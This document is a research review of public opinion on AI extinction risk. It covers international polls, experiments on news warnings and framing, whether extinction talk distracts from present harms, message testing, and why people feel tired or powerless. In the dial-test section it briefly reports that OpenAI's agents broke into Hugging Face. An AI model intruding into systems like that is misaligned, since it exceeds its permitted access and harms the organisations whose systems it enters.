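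Limited awareness might explain some of the low concern. In the median country in 2025, 47% of adults had heard only a little about AI and 14% had heard nothing. But South Korea is a rich country with a large technology industry, so ignorance probably doesn't explain its low figure. News coverage is another possible explanation, since Piper and Pearman found that Indian outlets portrayed AI far more favourably than North American ones. The coverage could encourage optimism, or editors could be responding to optimistic readers.

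Attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that assists human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and distrust it in surveillance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans were almost evenly divided over whether AI would do more harm or good in health care (45% to 43%), but expected more harm in education by 64% to 27%.

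There is less research on attitudes outside the West. The United States accounts for 28% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, compared with 8% for China and 6% for India. Almost none of the research in any region covered artificial general intelligence, so most of what researchers know about non-Western opinion concerns AI in general or particular uses of it, rather than the fear that it could end humanity.

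## How do people respond to warnings about AI?

People who read or hear a warning about AI usually say straight afterwards that they are a little more worried. In the experiments below, worry rises by between about a third of a point and a point and a half on scales of roughly ten points. Warnings about extinction don't appear to make people care less about the harm AI already does. There is much less evidence on whether a warning leads anyone to act, for example by signing a petition or voting differently.

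### News articles and television reports

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that raises awareness of the risk of human extinction, tested seven real news items in April 2023. It recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and showed each item to 50 of them. Before and after seeing it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

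| News item | Named AI for the first time or ranked it higher | Change in average probability | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | About +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | Between 30% and 48% | About +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About +4 points | +0.9 |
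| Fox News video | About 30% | About +8 points | +0.7 |

Every item raised concern, but the ranking of the items is less reliable. With 50 people per item, chance alone can produce a gap of about 19 points in the first column, so The Economist's lead over CNN is not evidence of a real difference, and Fox's deficit is only borderline evidence of one.

The organisation suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in the most persuasive outlets, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox. But the outlets also ran different stories with different guests, so researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names to isolate the effect of trust.

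The test had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the article from the effect of answering the same questions twice. The list question is especially weak, because someone who has just read about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked for causes of extinction. Participants could also guess which answer the researchers hoped for and give it, which psychologists call a demand effect. The organisation also has an interest in showing that such coverage works, though it acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects and relied on self-reports.

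Before reading the articles, 12% of participants in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 7% in a similar test in December 2022. The organisation attributes the increase to the news coverage that followed ChatGPT's release.

### Essays, arguments and a public talk

An older experiment addressed two of these weaknesses. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander assigned his readers one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, about whether the universe is a simulation, served as a placebo. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained.

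That is the best evidence that a warning can have a lasting effect, but the participants were fans of a blog that often discussed AI, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. About a third of the 3,627 people who took the first survey didn't take the second. Alexander tried to limit demand effects by surveying only half the sample beforehand, so that the rest had no earlier answer to raise. A commenter pointed out that readers might still have agreed, out of politeness, with a writer they liked.

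Newcomers to the topic changed their views only slightly more than other readers in Alexander's experiment, but much more than other audience members at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after, and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or permanent loss of human power rose by about 6 percentage points, to 57%.

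| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Two of the ten experts (20%) lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that audience members, who had chosen to come, may have felt social pressure to report more worry after a talk designed to worry them.

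Strangers who read a short argument online changed their views far less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed them one of eleven brief arguments and asked again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by 1.3 percentage points.

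One of the eleven arguments, included as a dummy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling. So people may call an argument compelling without being persuaded by it, or without reading it closely.

### Warnings that include the other side

Journalists rarely print a warning without a reply. In AI Impacts' first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on the whole. The numbers are small, but they suggest that objections can more than cancel the effect of a warning.

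The Harvard audience also heard objections, such as Kestin's question about whether language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares could answer each objection. Who gets the last word in a news article could matter in the same way.

In an early experiment on framing, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 students one of four versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. One version stressed benefits such as better health care, one stressed dangers, one included both and one had neither. Students who read the version with both felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. No version changed how worried students were, how safe they thought AI was or what effect they expected it to have on society.

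Obozintsev tested about a dozen outcomes, so a single positive result could easily be due to chance. The dangers in the article were also mild. It warned that insurers might raise fees for depressed customers and that bosses might learn when staff are bored. The experiment therefore shows little about how people react to warnings of catastrophe.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

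In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public judges risk, quotes and responds to this plea. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case to Nature's in Scientific American in 2023. They wanted policy to be based on relevant research, and complained that too much of what passes for research comes from corporate labs and is hidden by trade secrecy.

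*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from real harm. The paper argues that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. More investment also needn't reduce attention to harm, since companies worry about immediate failures that damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

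The argument that warnings about extinction distract from AI's immediate harms can be about individuals, who might worry less about discrimination, or about institutions, which have limited money and time. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individuals in three experiments with 10,800 people. Through Prolific, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

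Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants in each experiment to four groups. One group read five headlines with opening sentences about AI as a threat to humanity, one read five about its immediate dangers, and one read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have.

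The extinction headlines did what one would expect. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The first figure is as large as if 28 people in every 100 had moved up one step. For distraction, the relevant question is what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
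|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Only the first is statistically reliable after Hoes and Gilardi adjust for the number of tests. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

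The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold after adjustment (0.051 against 0.05). It may be a real contrast effect, since a biased hiring program can look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But it didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Based on the published figures, the true change in perceived impact in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

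Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that reading five headlines about existential risk doesn't make people forget about bias, misinformation or job losses. Weeks of coverage might have a different effect, because time spent on extinction in a newscast leaves less for present harms such as wrongful arrests, whereas the survey asked every participant about present harms.

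*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

After the 2023 extinction statement, institutions differed in how much they focused on catastrophe. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. These examples don't show what the institutions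 would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The argument for talking about jobs and children

Some people who worry about extinction think it is the wrong risk to warn the public about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of extinction warnings haven't mobilised people, and that warnings about jobs and children would. They work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, two organisations concerned with AI's effects, and for Blue State, a campaign agency. They hope people who mobilise over everyday harms will also create demand for rules that reduce catastrophic risk.

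Researchers have proposed three psychological reasons why people dismiss warnings about AI. First, people avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic even to the well educated. Third, people engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

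The paper addresses the objection that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence opinion. It replies that millions of viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. By that reasoning, an extinction warning could work if people had an example to connect it to.

Internet searches give some evidence of public interest in AI risk. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letters about AI and the British AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed ChatGPT for his suicide. The timing suggests that his story may have prompted the searches, but searches are an imperfect measure of concern. A worried person may not type either phrase, and a parent who searched for regulation after that story may have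 wanted rules for chatbots rather than for superintelligence.

The team then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest overall, followed by children, and extinction scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

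A forced choice ranks messages clearly but doesn't measure the size of any effect. Someone who finds all four messages alarming still has to reject one, so the low rank of extinction is compatible with the Existential Risk Observatory's finding that articles about extinction raise concern. The wording of a single message can also change a theme's score. One message about an AI therapist that made the user "doubt what's even real anymore" scored so low that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

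The paper favours warnings about job loss, but focus groups suggest that even the most compelling message may not lead people to call a member of Congress. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* offers a simpler explanation for the weak response to extinction warnings than that people avoid thinking about death. In its 2023 research, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of opponents, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change.

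### What happened to that argument in 2026

In 2026, some campaigners focused on everyday concerns and others on the risk of human extinction. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for election campaigns, emphasises jobs, energy bills and children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to tell their followers that AI could wipe out humanity.

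Most Americans said they had followed the September news about the companies' calls for a slowdown. This shows that extinction can hold the public's attention, and it is evidence against the idea that most people shut out such messages. But in YouGov's polls, only liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, so the warnings may affect only part of the public.

However, people can pay attention to a warning without acting on it. The clearest public action against AI in 2026 was local opposition to data centres, which people can see and which may raise their electricity bills. No comparable public movement has formed around extinction, and the voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a top issue. On this point, the evidence supports Trippenbach and colleagues' argument.

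Some politicians have responded to warnings about AI by supporting regulation. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. He says people who advised the group to talk about "current issues" instead were wrong. In the United States, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing after the September warnings, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

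Alfour's result doesn't refute the paper, because a lawmaker in a private briefing differs from a stranger choosing between messages online. ControlAI also had no comparison group of lawmakers who heard about jobs. More of them might have signed up, or they might have supported a different law.

That second possibility is a serious problem for the strategy of starting with everyday harms. Workers who fear for their jobs may demand help with jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on experiments with more than 1,000 social media videos. Videos that blamed AI's harm to workers on billionaires and large companies increased support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The example script in the report offers guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, but nothing to keep AI under human control. It also claims, without a source,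 that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, so a message that tests well may still be misleading.

The most useful evidence on how to combine the two approaches comes from Engagious, a research firm that tested scripts about AI safety on conservative and liberal men and women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each sentence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in late July and mid-August.

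In the first script, the firm cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk had sounded like speculation to them in July, but now it seemed plausible.

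This supports the claim that people need a concrete example, but not the claim that they can't engage with catastrophe. The firm recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the break-in, and only then discussing future disasters and regulation. The two rounds also differed in other ways. The second script included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and left out the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves. The firm doesn't report the number of participants or any measured change, so "sizable" is its own description of the effect.

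### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The dial tests suggest that executives' warnings are not very persuasive to conservatives, at least when they rely only on the executives' authority. Serazio's point that a warning can double as advertising may help explain this, though Engagious didn't ask people whether they suspected the executives of selling something. The first round also didn't include a version in which scientists or former employees gave the same warning.

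Of all the arguments AI Impacts tested, an appeal to experts was the worst at raising people's estimates. It said that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, but participants' average estimate was already 24%. One commenter suggested that people may have moved towards the number they had just read. If so, the familiar statistic that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction could reassure people who had expected worse.

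The closest evidence on warnings from clergy is a January 2026 survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The survey, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), showed voters five unattributed quotations. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment" (60%), followed by Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man (44%) and Sam Altman's statement on scientific progress (38%). They agreed least with the quotations from the investors David Sacks (35%) and Marc Andreessen (32%).

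The survey shows which statements people liked, but it can't show whether the Pope is a good messenger because the quotations were anonymous. The statements also made very different claims, and it is easier to agree that engineers should have morals than to agree with Andreessen's claim that AI is a "moral obligation". A proper test would randomly attribute the same sentence to different people, such as the Pope, an executive, a professor and a former employee.

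No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to warnings from former employees of AI companies, even though Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the largest wave so far of news coverage of the risk of extinction from AI.

### From stated concern to action

Most of these researchers measured what people said within minutes of receiving a message. Those answers can differ from what people believe, which policies they support and what they do.

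Asking people how much a warning changed their concern is the weakest way to measure its effect. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. But people can't easily remember how worried they were before, and the question implies that they should have changed. Researchers can get more reliable results by asking the same question before and after, or by comparing people who read the article with people who read something else.

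Even when people's answers change after a warning, their beliefs may not have changed. One participant in AI Impacts' survey rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then lowered their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 26% to 0%. People also gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number, probably because the buttons made answers below 5% look normal. An estimate that depends on the answer format is unlikely to influence how anyone votes. A firmly held belief would last for weeks and affect answers to related questions.

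Public support for regulating AI is already high. Engagious found that participants backed all six regulations it proposed, including an emergency off switch and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants people to agree with regulation may therefore gain little by frightening them. It would gain more if they cared enough about the issue to choose a candidate based on it, but surveys that measure only agreement don't show this.

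Whether people act on a warning is the hardest response to measure and the most informative. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they asked people to compare messages and didn't count signatures. One of the 19 outcomes in Hoes and Gilardi's studies was signing a petition for responsible AI, though their short article reports only ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

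A better experiment would randomly assign people to read messages of equal length about jobs, children, loss of control or extinction, and give another group an article about AI with no warning. Some participants would also read a reply to the warning, as they would in a newspaper. The researchers would follow up after a week and again after three months, ideally with a survey that seemed unrelated, so that people had less reason to repeat the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The survey would measure concern about present and future harms and ask people to rank AI against other issues. It would then let them sign a real petition or donate part of their payment.

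Such a study needs many participants because few people act on anything they read. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who act, averaged across the two groups, and d is the difference between the groups' shares. If 10% of people sign the petition after a neutral article and 12% after a warning, p is 0.11 and d is 0.02, so each group needs about 3,900 people. The Existential Risk Observatory had 50 people per news item. Hoes and Gilardi's largest study had about 1,200 per group, if its four groups were equal in size.

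## Why do many people feel tired or powerless about AI risk?

Most Americans feel they have little control over AI's place in their lives, and most Britons think they would struggle to avoid AI if they tried. There is much less evidence that people are tired of hearing about its dangers. The two feelings are easy to confuse because either may lead people to avoid warnings about AI.

### Three reasons for doing nothing

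Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone and carries on as before may have issue fatigue, weariness with a topic after long exposure to news about it. They may also lack efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that they could carry it out. Or the issue may have low salience for them because other problems concern them more.

| | Fatigue | Powerlessness | Low salience |
|---|---|---|---|
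| Typical thought | I've heard enough about this | Nothing I do would matter | I have more urgent problems |
| Question that would detect it | Do you avoid news about AI? | Could people like you change how AI develops? | Which issues matter most to you? |
| What might change it | Less repetition | A response that works | A danger closer to home |

One person can have all three reasons. A poll that records only whether people signed a petition or watched the news can't separate them.

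### How much control people feel they have

According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% of US adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 30% said they had some and 13% a good deal. In the same survey, 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who weren't sure fell from 26% to 21%, so some of the increase may have come from people who had previously been unsure.

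*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026. Seventy per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, a young American complained about the AI answers in Google searches: "It's forced upon me. I have no option to not use it".

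These questions concern AI in daily life, so the answers may not show whether people feel powerless about AI risk. Someone who can't avoid AI in a search engine may still believe that Congress could stop companies from building superintelligence.

Questions about confidence in government come closer to measuring the second kind of powerlessness. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which the share confident that the government could regulate AI properly fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, though chance could explain a change that small.

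Yet in a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many people therefore seem to want the government to act, even though they don't expect it to act well. Such distrust isn't quite the same as feeling powerless, since a voter may distrust the present government and expect the next one to do better.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people feel tired or powerless about AI risk because they already doubted that the system works for them, and they see AI as one more part of it. In their survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents saw technological change as something that happens to them. Forty-two per cent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. People on lower incomes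 were more worried about AI. If they're right about the cause, better information about AI wouldn't be enough to make people feel more powerful.

### Are people tired of the subject?

Direct measures of fatigue with AI news are harder to find than measures of how much control people feel they have. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many words as they liked. Only 14% chose "overwhelmed" and 11% "indifferent", compared with 54% for "cautious", 47% for "concerned" and 31% for "curious".

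In a Pew survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 33% of workers felt overwhelmed about how employers will use AI in the workplace. This isn't an exact measure of fatigue, because the figure is specific to the workplace and a person can feel overwhelmed by the technology without having seen much news about it.

Another question gives evidence against widespread fatigue. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked people whether everything they had heard or read about AI made it a bigger deal than it really is, made it a smaller deal, or described it about right. More people said smaller (36%) than bigger (21%), and another 36% said about right. People who were sick of the subject would probably have said that others were making too much of it. By then, the share who had heard a lot about AI had risen from 26% to 47% in three years.

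That survey was done fifteen months before extinction warnings were the top story on newscasts, so the public may have tired of the subject since. But most Americans said they had followed the September news about a slowdown, so they were evidently still paying attention then.

The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them worried has fallen over three years to about four in ten. Fatigue could explain this, but so could familiarity, since the people who used AI most were more optimistic. Other pollsters, using different questions, have found worry steady or rising over the same period.

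### A threat without a remedy

The best-known explanation of why a frightening message might make people turn away is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In this model, people who receive a warning first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message. If the threat frightens them, they then judge whether they can do anything about it.

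When people see an effective response that they can carry out, they try to reduce the danger, which Witte calls danger control. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them. Witte calls this fear control.

A headline from September 2026 shows how this might work for AI. Six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Society of Environmental Journalists' website featured SEJ's *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026). A reader who follows Witte's steps would make four judgements:

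- **How bad would it be?** The headline mentions the end of humanity, and the opening lines describe a bioweapon attack, a global drone war and a nuclear bomb.
- **Could it happen to me?** "Humanity" includes the reader, although "could possibly" leaves room for doubt.
- **Would any response work?** Neither the headline nor the opening lines suggest one.
- **Could I carry it out?** Without a response, the reader has nothing to carry out.

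According to the model, a reader who takes the threat seriously will turn to fear control. The headline's question about how people should "process" the danger encourages this, because it is about managing a feeling.

Witte and her colleagues later turned the model into a simple score:

score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive score, meaning that efficacy is rated higher than threat, predicts danger control, and a negative score predicts fear control. For example, a reader who rates the threat 5 out of 5 and her efficacy 2 out of 5 has a score of −3. If a second article only repeats the threat, her score stays at −3. If it instead describes a bill she could support, without frightening her further, her efficacy might rise to 4 and her score to −1.

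Most of the evidence for the model comes from health campaigns on subjects such as smoking, vaccination and AIDS. In a review of that research, Witte and Allen (2000) found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they also gave people good reason to think the recommended action would work. Strong warnings that gave little reason to think so produced the most defensive reactions.

*Appealing to Fear*, a larger review by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), supports only part of this. It combined 127 papers and found that warnings worked better when they told people what to do, but had some effect even when they didn't. It found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. These findings suggest that a warning without a remedy is less effective than one with a remedy, but doesn't generally make people less willing to act.

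None of this establishes how the model applies to AI. Smokers can quit, and doctors know that quitting helps, but people who fear superintelligence have no comparable remedy, and experts disagree about what would work. Jennifer O'Connell complains that people who warn about AI never name a project that a government could shut down, which in Witte's terms is a complaint about efficacy.

### Avoiding the news

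Issue fatigue begins with repetition rather than fear. In a 2014 study, the German researchers Kuhlmann, Schumann and Wolling described it in people who had followed a long-running political issue until they no longer wanted to see or hear about it. Such people may still think the issue is important, but they are tired of coverage that goes on without telling them much that is new.

Many people avoid news in general. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2024*, which covers 47 markets, found that 39% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news. The same share felt worn out by the amount of it, up from 28% in 2019. Nic Newman, the report's lead author, said that people who avoid the news selectively often do so because they feel powerless over the huge events it describes.

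Asking people whether they avoid AI news wouldn't show whether they felt tired or powerless unless the pollster also asked why. An editor might help tired readers by running fewer stories, while readers who feel powerless might prefer stories about what a regulator, a company or a voter could do.

These findings come from studies of politics and of news as a whole. The risk of extinction from AI led the news for perhaps two weeks in September 2026, a short time compared with coverage of a war or a pandemic. People who follow AI closely have heard similar warnings since 2023 and may well be tired of them, but they aren't typical of the public. Surveying the same people every few months about whether they avoid AI news, and why, would show whether fatigue is growing.

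### Competition between worries

A third explanation is that people can worry about only so much. The psychologist Elke Weber applied this idea, known as the "finite pool of worry", to climate change in a 2006 paper, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. If this is right, people who become more worried about rent, illness or war should become less worried about other dangers, including AI.

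Researchers used the pandemic to test this. Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned the same British people about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the first lockdown began. Their concern about the climate had hardly changed. Sisco and colleagues (2023), who studied several countries, found more support for a finite pool of attention than for a finite pool of worry. People remained worried about the climate while they talked and read more about the virus.

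In the closest test for AI, by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction did not reliably lower people's ratings of AI's present harms. But participants rated how likely and serious the harms were, not how much they worried about them, and the experiment compared only harms from AI. It therefore can't show whether a rise in food prices makes people worry less about superintelligence.

A limit on attention would fit the polls better than a limit on worry. People can worry about both AI and their rent, even if they only have time to act on one. A limit on attention could explain why most Americans say they are concerned about AI when a pollster asks, yet few name it as a leading issue.

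### Digital resignation

In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described another form of powerlessness, which they called digital resignation: people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In an earlier survey of Americans, Turow and his colleagues found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

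Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling. A company can publish a privacy policy that few people could understand, hide a setting several menus deep, or describe tracking in soothing terms. Customers who try to protect themselves and fail eventually stop trying. They seem not to care, and the company can present their silence as consent.

Pew's questions on AI resemble Turow's. If 57% of Americans feel they have little control and 61% want more, at least 18% must feel both, because the two figures add up to 118%, and as many as 57% could. Draper and Turow's idea fits well where companies add AI to products that people already use. Gottfried and colleagues report that in February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

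Resignation need not be permanent. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government tracker survey conducted after ChatGPT's release, found that people felt they had limited control over their personal data, but a growing share agreed that organisations are held to account when they misuse it. Visible penalties might persuade people that complaining is worthwhile, although the survey doesn't show what caused the change.

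The idea applies less well to the risk of extinction. Draper and Turow wrote about personal data, which a company could let each customer withhold, but no individual can opt out of the danger from a superintelligent system.

### Talk of inevitability

Journalists and executives may make people feel more powerless when they present AI as unstoppable, as the three newspapers in Magalhães and Smit's study did. The idea of an AI race, which Coxon said kept worried researchers at work, may have a similar effect, because a reader who accepts it will conclude that no single company, or perhaps country, could make much difference.

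In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology arrives and society then adapts to it. She argues that this belief hides the people who make the decisions, "making change seem inevitable when it is actually a choice".

Research on other subjects suggests that people can also come to like what they can't prevent. The psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) compared attitudes just before and just after several political changes took effect. When San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property came into force, for instance, people quickly came to view it more favourably. Laurin proposes that people look for reasons to accept a situation once it is real.

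AI hasn't followed that pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in Pew's surveys, though Pew changed the question slightly. Views of AI became more negative over much the same period, as the Quinnipiac University Poll also found. People may feel powerless because they hear that AI is inevitable, but hearing this evidently hasn't led them to approve of it.

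None of these studies measures how such talk affects readers. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of the same article, one describing AI development as unstoppable and the other describing it as a decision that companies and governments make, and then asking whether action would be worthwhile.

### Why people who fear AI go on using it

The blog SmarterArticles points out an apparent contradiction in YouGov's October 2025 survey. More than half of respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The blog describes a reader who hears an extinction warning and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email.

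In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% were in both groups. The real overlap is probably much larger, since young adults use chatbots more than older adults and are also more negative about AI's effect on society.

People can use chatbots and fear superintelligence without being inconsistent. A chatbot that drafts an email is useful now, while superintelligence doesn't yet exist. Someone who gives up the chatbot loses all the benefit and has almost no effect on whether a company builds superintelligence. A driver who wants a higher petrol tax is in a similar position, because driving less would barely affect the climate unless millions of other people did the same.

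Many people also have limited freedom to stop using chatbots. In the same Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work, and some of these adults presumably have an employer or colleagues who expect them to.

Paying for an AI subscription is harder to reconcile with the belief that customers' money drives the race and that a boycott would slow it down. Euronews (2026) reports that movements against AI have begun to form, including a group called "QuitGPT". Someone who supports its aims but keeps paying for ChatGPT should be able to explain why. But anyone who thinks the boycott will fail can consistently keep the subscription and ask for regulation instead.

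Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, based on a survey of 5,154 adults from an opt-in panel in the summer of 2026.

Regular use may still change how people feel about the danger. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%. People who gain confidence from directing a chatbot may also feel in control of AI in general, though the survey didn't test this.

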